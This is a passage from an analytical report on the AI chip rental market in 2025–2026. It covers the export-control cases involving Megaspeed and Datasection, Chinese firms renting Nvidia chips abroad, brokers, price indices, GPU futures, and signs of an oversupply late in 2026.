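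Megaspeed also lost its place at the Malaysian site of Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that the cloud company Zenlayer had replaced Megaspeed there. Bridge gave no reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). It was seeking to double an existing loan to at least $5 billion, so a tenant under investigation could have been a problem for its lenders.

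On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies, including Swiftdata and Speedmatrix, to its Entity List. Exporting, re-exporting or transferring controlled American technology to them now requires a licence. The department will review applications under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed may therefore struggle to get spare parts for machines it already has.

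The listing is awkward for Alibaba as a creditor. If Megaspeed can't provide the computing time that Apex paid for, Apex may want to take the servers pledged as collateral. But Apex is on the list too, so transferring the servers to it would probably require an American licence.

The department said there was a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling. Alibaba called the listing a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal means to protect its rights. Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The company has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance.

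The Justice Department is leading the American criminal case. Singapore's police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases, but said they had received limited information from the United States and other countries. Democrats in the House of Representatives are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

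Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still looking into it. He acknowledged that others had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The day before, Teter had given House committees an account that lawmakers said contradicted Jensen Huang's, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he was willing to subpoena Nvidia's board.

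### Nvidia's discretion over its partners

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Jensen Huang's defence is that chips pass through many companies, and that the smuggled ones came from "our customers' customers' customer". That is reasonable when a server cabinet changes hands several times after Nvidia sells the parts. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had chosen it as a partner, reportedly introduced it to its main customer and visited its data centres.

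Nvidia's usual tests of a buyer's readiness would not have exposed Megaspeed's dependence on its Chinese customer, Alibaba. Alibaba was a very large customer that paid early, which made Megaspeed look like a safe buyer but also made Alibaba its main source of money. In a check of Megaspeed's independence from Alibaba, the same prepayments would have been a warning sign.

Nvidia also had little reason to check Megaspeed more closely, because its sales staff wanted to keep Alibaba's business and strict checks could have sent it elsewhere. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia has also developed software to help detect smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The software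 could help find chips after a sale, but other GPU clouds can't learn from these changes how Nvidia chooses its partners.

Because Nvidia keeps its decisions private, Alice Huang could claim special access and investors had no way to check. If they believed her, the claim could help her raise money and sign customers even if Jensen Huang never did anything for her. The resulting orders and customers would then make Megaspeed a stronger candidate for chips under Nvidia's ordinary rules.

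Nvidia's records could settle much of the question of whether Megaspeed got preferred access. They should show when Megaspeed ordered, when Nvidia or its server makers delivered, and how long comparable buyers in the region waited for the same chips. Megaspeed's partner status and Alibaba's money would be enough to explain its supply if it waited about as long as the others, but Nvidia would have to explain why if Megaspeed repeatedly got chips before buyers who had ordered earlier and were equally ready for them.

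## Datasection and Tencent: renting Nvidia chips outside China

Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging service WeChat, faces the same American export controls as Alibaba. In late 2025 the Financial Times identified Tencent as the main customer of Datasection, a Tokyo company that had mostly analysed data for marketing departments before it became a GPU cloud provider. Datasection publishes its contracts in stock-exchange notices, so its prices are much easier to check than Megaspeed's.

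### Who does what

Datasection buys servers from Taiwanese manufacturers and installs them in data centres it rents. It sells the computing time through NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company founded in October 2022, which signs the contract with the customer. In the year to March 2026, NowNaw accounted for ¥30.5 billion of Datasection's ¥33.6 billion in revenue, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Datasection's revenue the year before was ¥2.9 billion.

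Datasection describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. Asianet Newsable reports that when Barron's asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don’t say yes; I don’t say no." ServerNews, summarising the Financial Times article, says NowNaw's role as intermediary was meant to protect data. NowNaw also develops Datasection's software for running large groups of GPUs and handles some maintenance.

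### Why the arrangement was lawful in 2025

American rules controlled who could receive an advanced chip, but generally not who could use one over the internet. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company is located elsewhere. Datasection is Japanese and would own the chips, so Tencent could rent them without receiving any.

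The Biden administration issued a broader rule in January 2025 that would have closed this route, according to ServerNews. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia told Barron's that the export rules allow such clouds by design. Datasection said that both Nvidia and the Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips.

Some legal risk remained. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that the Commerce Department could blacklist foreign companies for training AI models for Chinese customers if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if nobody had broken an export rule.

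### Three years or five

Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) gives the terms of the first contract. Datasection would supply 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a planned site in Osaka Prefecture for $135.3 million a year. The contract lasts three years, and Datasection can extend it by two more at its discretion. The total would be $406 million over three years or $677 million over five.

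ServerNews instead reports a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, but also says the chips are reserved for Tencent for three years. The company's notice is the better source, and $406 million is exactly three years' rent. The five years ServerNews reports probably already include the extension.

If the customer pays for every hour, the rent is $3.09 per GPU-hour. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for the hardware, or $54,400 per chip. The table uses the earlier cost formula with a 10% cost of capital and assumes the chips are worthless at the end. The lower running cost, 60 cents an hour, comes from the earlier example. The higher one, 89 cents, is based on CoreWeave's cost per megawatt and the 2 kilowatts per chip that Datasection plans for its sites. Both include power and building space.

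| Years of rent at $3.09 | Hardware cost per hour | Left if running costs are $0.60 | Left if running costs are $0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.50 | −$0.01 | −$0.30 |
| 5 | $1.64 | $0.85 | $0.56 |
| 7 | $1.28 | $1.21 | $0.92 |

Datasection would at best break even over three years, so its profit depends on what it earns from the chips afterwards. With the extension, it would keep $25–37 million a year.

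The extension is worth more to Datasection because Datasection decides whether to use it. If B200 rents fell to $1.50 by 2028, Datasection could extend the contract and collect about $70 million a year more than it would at market rents. If rents rose to $4.00, it could let the contract end and find a customer at the new price. Nvidia sells similar protection to GPU clouds for a share of their revenue, but Datasection's notice mentions no charge for the option.

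The protection depends on NowNaw's ability to pay. NowNaw has share capital of ¥10 million, about $62,000, and its finances are confidential. It could hardly pay $135 million a year unless its own customer had also agreed to stay for the extra two years, and the terms of its agreement with that customer are not public.

### Tencent's service ran on other chips

The Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Datasection's chips near Osaka. Some of the B200 servers arrived in August 2025, according to Datasection's *The First Shipment of GPU Servers Equipped with NVIDIA B200s Has Arrived* (2025). But Datasection's *Notice of Revision to Consolidated Earnings Forecast* (2026) shows that by March 2026 the first Japanese project had produced no revenue and the company still owed $252 million for its servers.

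By then the project had moved from Osaka to Inzai, east of Tokyo. Datasection (2026) says it made the move because the customer wanted less delay in sending and receiving data. It also switched to the newer B300 chip, ordering 5,080 for about $325 million, or $64,000 each. If the rent stayed at $135.3 million and running costs were 60 cents an hour, Datasection would have $0.51 an hour left after costs over five years, down from $0.85. The $3.09 contract is therefore good evidence of the price the parties agreed in July 2025, but not of what Datasection earned.

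The customer was using machines owned by another company, which Datasection calls only "the Partner". This service began in mid-September 2025, and the October bill was $25.8 million, according to Datasection's *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025). From January to March 2026 the bill averaged $33.2 million a month, nearly three times the monthly rent in the original contract.

The partner took part of the profit. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Revision to Earnings Forecast* (2025) more than doubled the company's revenue forecast to ¥34.8 billion but cut its operating-profit forecast by 84% to ¥0.5 billion. Delays at its own data centre and higher overheads explain some of the cut. According to quarterly figures published by Google, the company's gross margin was about 12% in the last quarter of 2025 and 24% in the next. Those figures include its older businesses, so they only roughly indicate what it earned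 on the partner's chips. Even 12% would be a good return for a company that hadn't bought the hardware.

### What NowNaw earns

NowNaw's fee for serving the customer is unknown. The $3.09 is the price Datasection agreed to receive, so Tencent may be paying more. The companies have disclosed only one fee, which NowNaw paid to Datasection.

Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) says that in August 2026 it agreed to withdraw from the service that used the partner's chips, retroactive to April 1. NowNaw agreed to pay Datasection $35 million for structuring the project and referring the business. They negotiated the fee based on the gross profit they expected over the contract's remaining 18 months. At $33.2 million a month, the customer would have paid about $598 million in that time, so the fee is about 6% of the billing. If Datasection's gross margin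 on the service had been 12–24%, it gave up $72–143 million of gross profit for $35 million, but it no longer carried the contract's risks.

Datasection had been buying the partner's capacity through Inno Japan, a company NowNaw set up, and selling it to the customer through NowNaw. Because NowNaw was involved in both the purchase and the sale, Datasection was dispensable once the service was running. It is unclear from the notice whether the customer kept using the machines, but NowNaw would have had little reason to pay $35 million for a project that was ending.

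### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly planned a larger arrangement in Malaysia. *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Tanna and Christy, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 chips. Aolani would buy the systems from Aivres, the server maker that also supplied Megaspeed. ByteDance wanted the capacity for research outside China and for its customers abroad.

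The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip. At a 10% cost of capital and running costs of 60 cents per GPU-hour, Aolani would need to charge about $2.70 per GPU-hour to break even over five years, or $3.80 over three. Aolani's margin can't be calculated because the rent is not public.

Aolani's spokesman said the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware, only 4% of the planned amount. Like Datasection, it was a small company preparing to buy chips worth many times its existing business because a very large Chinese customer wanted to use them. That customer, ByteDance, could not legally take delivery without a licence, so a non-Chinese intermediary could earn money even if it had little experience of running data centres.

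### The rules tighten in 2026

A January 2026 rule from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, required some licence applicants to list remote users headquartered in China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The guidance did not address renting, and it allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had.

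The larger change took effect on November 19. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports new rules aimed at foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies in China and other restricted countries. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences to obtain advanced chips. This affects Aolani's plans in Malaysia and Datasection's in Thailand. Datasection agreed in June to install 4,696 B200s there, according to its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026).

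Datasection's business was already shrinking. On November 16 it cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 from ¥162.2 billion to ¥17.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026). The new forecast excluded the Japanese project. Datasection also gave up a data-centre lease in Australia after long talks with the customer about switching to B300s, and recorded about ¥3.1 billion in losses and provisions.

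UDN reports that Datasection's shares halved in four days and links the collapse to the new American rules. The rules may explain some of that fall, but they explain little of the cut in the forecast. The service using the partner's chips accounted for about half of the lost revenue, and Datasection had given it up in August. Most of the rest came from late projects and orders that had not come in. Fear of stricter rules could have influenced the August decision, which the company attributed only to "various circumstances".

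According to ServerNews, Datasection had the right to cancel its contracts if American rules changed. It thought it could easily find other customers, and expected to stop operating for about a week at worst. This was reasonable for working machines during a shortage, but most of Datasection's projects had none to offer a new customer.

### What the controls add to the price

The rent Datasection was to receive doesn't show the premium we would expect if export controls forced Chinese companies to pay much more for chips abroad. Datasection agreed to $3.09 in the same summer that Nvidia agreed to pay Lambda $3.71 for an unknown chip model. The $3.71 looks generous, so an ordinary American customer might have paid less than that.

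For the Sydney contract, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) puts the rent at $297 million a year plus a one-off $74 million for setup, and its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025) lists 10,000 B300 chips for the site. With the setup fee included, the price is $3.67 per GPU-hour over three years or $3.56 over five. In mid-2026, after rents had risen, SemiAnalysis used a figure of about $4.00 per GPU-hour for six-year American rentals of the related GB300. These comparisons do not clearly show that the Chinese customer pays a premium.

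The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smuggled servers with eight B200s sold in China for up to about $489,000, roughly 50% above the American price. The difference is about $20,000 per chip, which adds 61 cents to the hourly cost over five years of use, or 94 cents over three. Part of the premium pays smugglers for the risk of prosecution, and buyers may have to do without the manufacturer's support. A large listed company like Tencent had good reasons to avoid that market regardless of price.

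The main gap in the estimate is NowNaw's undisclosed fee. If it added 20% to Datasection's price, Tencent would pay $3.71, the same as Nvidia paid Lambda. For Tencent to pay 50% more than Nvidia did, NowNaw would have to add 80%. An agent seems unlikely to charge that much, especially when a customer as large as Tencent could approach other GPU clouds. While renting abroad was legal, the controls therefore probably added between 0% and 20% to a large Chinese developer's rent, compared with about 50% to the price of a smuggled server.

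Competition is the likely reason. Any GPU cloud outside China could offer to serve Tencent, so no intermediary could charge a high price merely for being foreign. The November rules remove much of that competition. Business Standard cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If Chinese developers lose most of that, they will bid more for whatever remains legally available, so prices agreed in 2025 will be a poor guide to what they pay.

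Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power and that the schedule for training Tencent's next models would probably suffer, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The GPU clouds that had been serving Chinese companies can offer their chips to developers elsewhere at the higher rents of late 2026.

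## Brokers, marketplaces and the resale of spare capacity

A GPU cloud that has lost a Chinese tenant can look for another tenant through a broker or an online marketplace. This part of the trade is the closest to an open market, because a start-up can ask for a few hundred chips and price mostly determines who gets them. But it is small. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most GPU rentals run for at least six months under privately negotiated contracts, and short rentals often use leftover capacity.

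### Finding the spare machines

Ornn, a New York start-up, finds capacity at GPU clouds and data centres for start-ups that will pay for short contracts, according to the newsletter Newcomer. Compute Exchange lets developers reserve capacity from more than 100 providers in one place. In July it also opened a market for used H100 and A100 chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). It matches each buyer's request with a supplier and helps close the deal and transport the chips. Hyperbolic runs a more automated marketplace, where owners list idle GPUs and customers rent them by the hour.

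San Francisco Compute is closer to a reseller. It inspects data centres and rents out their computing power itself, to customers from small start-ups to Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that San Francisco Compute's technology chief found AI servers running in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. A start-up that needs chips for a few weeks can't practically do that kind of search. Some start-ups have skipped the inspection and signed with providers that lack proper security.

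### What a 5% commission is worth

World Wide Technology, an American reseller, finds customers for GPU clouds such as Nebius. In CRN's *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*, its executive Chris Campbell gave the example of a customer renting 1,000 B300 chips for a year at $5 an hour each. The rental comes to $43.8 million, which Campbell rounded to $45 million. A 5% commission on $43.8 million would be about $2.2 million, or 25 cents per GPU-hour.

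The cloud company keeps about $2.22 an hour after hardware costs and the commission, nearly nine times what the reseller gets. This assumes a cost of about $2.53 an hour, which the earlier formula gives for five years of full use at the $64,000 per B300 that Datasection agreed to pay. But the cloud company has to find $64 million for the hardware and needs a good price for four more years after this customer leaves, while the reseller gets its money from the first year.

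Nebius told CRN that four or five customers were waiting for every group of chips it brought online, yet it was still offering resellers a commission. It said resellers help it reach new countries and large companies outside the AI industry, which may still be customers when AI developers need less. It also said resellers can earn margins that reach double digits if they add their own services, while the hyperscalers give them neither margin nor access to chips. Nebius was recruiting resellers at the time, so it had a reason to make that comparison.

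The marketplaces' fees are less clear. The articles by Newcomer and SiliconANGLE give none for Ornn or Compute Exchange. Ornn was raising money in late 2026 at a valuation of about $1 billion. If it charged 5%, it would have to arrange $1 billion of rentals to bring in $50 million. At Ornn's December price, that means renting out about 13,000 B200 chips all year. Two investors told Newcomer they had turned down deals in this business, partly because they weren't sure the shortage would last.

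### How the price indices are built

Several companies publish average rental prices. Silicon Data calculates an hourly index from about 100 sources, and Ornn publishes a Compute Price Index for several Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis discloses more about its method than either, in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Every hour it takes at most one price from each provider and averages them, giving more weight to hyperscalers than to GPU clouds and marketplaces. It rejects implausible jumps and fills short gaps with the last accepted price. For the H100, it also factors in contract prices from a survey.

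These indices mostly miss the private contracts under which the largest developers rent. They also track short rentals poorly, because a cloud company usually sets a fixed price for on-demand use (renting by the hour with no commitment) and changes it only when nearly all its machines are in use or too many are idle. The posted price can therefore stay the same for months while the chips sell out.

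That happened in early 2026. SemiAnalysis publishes both its composite index for the H100 and the range of prices it found for one-year contracts:

| H100, per GPU-hour | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| January–March 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

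Between October and March, the middle of the contract range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite index fell slightly. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so someone watching only the composite would have missed the start of the shortage.

Advertised prices can also be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October 2026 the median advertised price for renting an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the $2.74 recorded by an index of actual GPU cloud transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

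All three index makers have ties to the trade they measure. Ornn is a broker. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and uses them to check its survey. Silicon Data doesn't broker rentals, but its founder, Carmen Li, is also chief executive of Compute Exchange. Brokers see real transactions, which should make their data better, but they also tend to earn more when rents are high, so their reassurances about demand deserve some caution.

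### Rental prices from 2025 to December 2026

GPU rental prices fell for most of 2025. TrendForce, summarising a Financial Times report, puts the B200 at $3.20 an hour early in the year and $2.80 later. The average for the much older A100 had dropped from $2.40 to about $1.65, though some hyperscalers still charged more than $4 and small competitors charged as little as 40 cents. GPU clouds had plenty of machines and competed to rent them out before newer chips arrived. Many people expected H100 prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, became common.

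Demand for AI agents and image generators then used up the spare capacity. At the same time, memory prices rose so sharply that server makers charged much more for new machines, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled orders. CoreWeave had already raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and begun asking smaller customers for three-year instead of one-year contracts, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek site summarising the Wall Street Journal.

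Everyone agrees that B200 rents rose during 2026, but the indices differ widely on how much:

| B200, per GPU-hour, 2026 | Ornn | SemiAnalysis | Silicon Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | | | just under $5 |
| Early March | $2.31 | | |
| April | $4.95 | $3.68 | |
| Early August | | | $5.50–5.80 |
| Early September | $6.38 | $5.52 | |
| Early December | $8.92 | $6.62 | |

Ornn's spring figures come from the investor Tunguz, and Silicon Data's from 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The September and December figures come from a TechCrunch report that InternetUA published in Ukrainian. Silicon Data's price rose by about 15% in seven months, while Ornn's nearly quadrupled in nine, partly because it started from a low point in March. From April to December, Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's prices both rose by about 80%, although Ornn's December price was 35% higher than SemiAnalysis's. The indices seem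 more reliable for the direction of the market than for the price of a chip.

Tunguz found that jumps in the B200 price coincided with or soon followed major AI model releases. This could be because users rush to try each new model and its developer immediately needs more chips. But developers released so many models in this period that a price jump would often have fallen close to a release by chance.

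Older chips also became more expensive to rent. By October, H200 rents had risen 160% since January and H100 rents 35%, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose crypto fund has invested in Ornn, published those figures as a sign of strong demand. The rise was interrupted in late spring, when H200 rents fell by about 40% while Blackwell rents held up, according to Digital Today.

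The oldest chips are still rented out partly because of the buildings that house them. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that many older data halls can supply about 20 kilowatts per cabinet. An eight-chip A100 server needs 6.5 kilowatts, but a cabinet of GB200s or GB300s needs 120–140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. The owner of an older hall can't simply replace the A100s with Blackwell chips, so it keeps renting them out as long as the rent covers the running costs.

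Contract length affects the hourly price almost as much as the chip does. Anthropic pays Volta roughly $5.30 an hour for Nvidia's newest chips under its six-year contract. In December, a customer renting the older B200 by the hour paid $6.62 or $8.92, depending on the price index. Short-term customers pay more partly because the owner has to allow for idle time between customers.

### Futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Suppose a GPU cloud has 1,000 B200s on short rentals and sells futures covering the next year at $6.00 an hour. If the market price falls to $4.00, the cloud loses about $17.5 million in rent, and the buyers of the futures pay it the same amount. If the price rises to $8.00, the cloud pays them. Futures could provide some of the protection of Nvidia's promise to rent unsold capacity, without giving Nvidia a share of the revenue or any say over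 who gets support, but the cloud would still have to find its own customers.

CME, the Chicago exchange company, plans futures based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices. On May 19, 2026, its competitor ICE announced futures based on Ornn's index, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. Neither exchange's futures have regulatory approval, and CME has postponed its planned October 5 start. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, has asked for public comments on such contracts. In Newcomer's view, this could test whether computing power is standardised and easy enough to trade. A start-up, Liquid Compute, has also applied to open an exchange.

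The disagreement between the indices is a serious problem for these plans. If the cloud's own rents in the example fall to $3.50 while the index falls only to $4.50, the cloud loses $21.9 million and gets back $13.1 million from the futures. A lender would have to judge how often such a shortfall might happen before treating the futures as protection for its loan. Ornn's and Silicon Data's indices also moved so differently in 2026 that futures based on one would have paid out a very different sum from futures based on the other.

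### Rents or margins as a measure of scarcity

Estimating the margin on a private contract takes many assumptions. Volta's contract could produce anything from a $1.1 billion loss to a $2.1 billion profit, depending on which plausible costs are assumed for hardware, financing and staff. Rental prices require no such estimate. They also change within days or months, while a six-year contract reflects conditions in the month it was signed.

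The one-year price of an old chip is probably the best single measure of scarcity rent. In October 2025, when clouds were still competing for customers, a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour. Hindustan Times reports that SemiAnalysis's price had risen 60% a year later, which gives $2.72. As with the Hopper renewals, higher costs can explain little of that increase. If $1.70 was roughly the price without a shortage, about $1.02 of the new price, or more than a third, is scarcity rent, which comes to about $8,900 a year for each chip.

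Hourly prices overstate how scarce chips are for large developers, because the people who pay them couldn't arrange anything else. They may be a better guide to what a small company faces. If the price rises from $1.70 to $2.72 an hour, the increase could go to the cloud company, its lenders, its landlord or a tenant who sublets. Finding out who receives it requires accounts and contract terms like those CoreWeave and Bitdeer publish.

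### SpaceX and Meta as landlords

Some of the largest suppliers of spare capacity originally bought their chips to train their own models. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, rents GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Google for $920 million a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. The Anthropic deal was reportedly worth $45 billion, or three years at that rate. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that the deal has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, and that the monthly payment would reach $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

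These totals are far from guaranteed, because SpaceX's customers can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial committed period, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would then be committed to only about $9.3 billion at any time. Volta and Nscale would have struggled to borrow against contracts with such terms. SpaceX can accept them more easily because it has other businesses and could use the returned chips for its own models.

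In late November 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered the chips to new customers from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price of $6.53. SpaceX also cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 to $10–12, closer to what its largest customers pay.

Those cuts are large, but they started from very high prices. Suppose SpaceX paid $64,000 for each Blackwell chip, with the same financing and running costs as in the earlier examples. At $10 an hour, it would break even over five years even if the chip sat idle three-quarters of the time. The price probably won't stay at $10 for that long, but SpaceX had plenty of room to lower it before losing money.

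Meta, which is spending up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, also plans to sell spare capacity, and its shares rose about 10% on the news. Meta has said that others offered it multiples of what it had paid for capacity. It had an interest in telling investors this, but the claim is believable because Nebius was asking three to five times the estimated price per megawatt of Meta's five-year contract for rentals of up to six months. A tenant paying Meta's price and allowed to sublet could charge a similar multiple of its own rent, at least for part of its capacity and for a few months.

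The Decoder interprets Meta's plan as a sign that building better models of its own isn't a good enough use of all its hardware. That may be right, but a company would also do this if outsiders were willing to pay more for a chip than its own researchers could earn with it.

### Companies that rent in order to resell

Inference companies run AI models for other businesses and usually charge by the token. Many have owned no chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes how they lease computing capacity from clouds and resell it through this service. Their customers can pay for a few seconds of a chip's time, so they sell computing power in much smaller amounts than any broker does.

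Over the year, the GPU rents that inference companies pay have risen while the token prices they charge have fallen (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Suppose a company rents a chip for $4.00 an hour and earns $6.00 an hour from its tokens. If token prices fall by 60%, the same output earns $2.40. Better software might restore the $6.00 by making the chip produce two and a half times as many tokens. But if the rent has meanwhile risen to $5.00, the company's margin would still fall by half, from $2.00 to $1.00 an hour.

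Some inference companies have begun to buy chips because they couldn't rent enough. Owning chips protects them from rising rents but leaves them with the hardware if rents fall. Others have signed longer leases. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rents rose 20–70% in a year, pushing growing start-ups to sign three-year contracts or buy chips directly.

A three-year contract rarely matches what a start-up needs. A developer that trains models may use every chip for some months and few of them between training runs. If it rents 4,000 B200s at $4.00 an hour each and they sit idle for four months of the year, the idle time costs it $46.7 million. Subletting them for those months at $3.00 would recover $35.0 million. Subletting at SemiAnalysis's December price of $6.62 would cover the full cost and make a profit of $30.6 million.

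In December 2026 brokers described such sublets in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. One said that a well-known AI start-up was reselling spare capacity even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another broker had expected developers to rent out their machines between training runs. UDN writes that some of these companies regret renting so much. At the prices above, companies that signed early in the year and can sublet by the month should be doing well. The regret makes more sense for those that signed near the autumn peak or can only transfer the remaining years of a contract.

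### A glut or mismatched contracts?

The resale reports appeared in the same week as news of falling prices. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, with server sellers offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock. An executive at an inference company said that multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the inference company Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year leases for B200s and B300s at prices up to 20% below October's average.

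Broader data show a smaller fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, as reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. This was the first monthly fall SemiAnalysis had recorded for many kinds of contract. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24, but in early December it was still 40% higher than three months earlier.

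NOWnews reports that 59% of attendees at a trading event for GPU contracts, run by Haight Street Compute, wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. These percentages are a poor measure of how many chips were for sale or sought, and sellers have more reason to attend when private buyers are hard to find. But in the spring, sellers would hardly have needed such an event to find buyers.

The new American export rules are one likely cause. When clouds abroad had to stop serving Chinese companies, their chips came back onto the market. Finn Puklowski, who runs the GPU cloud General Compute, put the returning capacity at perhaps one gigawatt and thought this was too little to cause an extraordinary glut. Going by Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt, that is only three to five weeks of its data-centre sales, but it is a lot for the much smaller short-term rental market to absorb at once. Ornn's head of markets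 called the dip a one-off. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) adds that expensive financing and unfinished data centres have reduced demand for chips, since developers that can't install or pay for them can't take advantage of lower prices.

Resale alone is weak evidence of a glut. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants dividing up their rented chips and subletting them in early 2026, when nearly all capacity was sold out. Long contracts had forced buyers to take more than they needed at any one time, and other companies were desperate for the excess. As more suppliers demanded three-year contracts, this spare capacity should have grown even if total demand kept up.

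A surplus and a shortage can exist at the same time. While SpaceX was looking for tenants for 50,000 H200s, Musk was asking to rent GB300s that were already running. He wanted them for inference, so that SpaceX could use more of its own large data centre for training. He said that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large groups with fast networks. Musk rents out large groups himself, so he had a reason to say this, but the difference is plausible because a developer training a large model can't easily replace one connected group of chips with dozens of small ones in different buildings.

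Mismatched sizes and dates don't fully explain why multi-year rents fell so much more than hourly ones. The price of a long contract is roughly the average of the hourly prices people expect over its life. If they expect $6.00 this year, $5.00 next year and $4.00 the year after, a fair three-year price is $5.00 an hour. If they instead expect $6.00, $2.50 and $1.50, the fair price falls by a third to $3.33, even though this year's price hasn't changed. The November prices fit this pattern fairly well, which suggests that chips were still scarce but some buyers no longer expected them to stay scarce for three years.

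Some evidence supports their doubt. TechCrunch, as summarised by UDN, cites data from the AI marketplace OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp showing that total spending on AI has stalled, partly because usage has not grown enough to offset lower token prices. The data cover only some customers and conflict with Nvidia's account of rising usage. If they are representative, companies that rent chips will earn less from them and bid less at renewal.

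Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, warned in October that GPU rents would go into "freefall" if supply exceeded demand, IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'* reported. He compared the situation with the fibre-optic networks built around 2000. Once a chip is installed, its owner gains from renting it out at any price above the cost of running it for another hour. In the earlier example, that running cost was at most 60 cents, while the full cost was $2.34. Even with a fairly small surplus, owners competing to fill idle machines could therefore push rents far below what they need to repay their loans. In early December, B200 rents were still more than ten times the running cost in that example.

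## Which developers get the capacity to train frontier models

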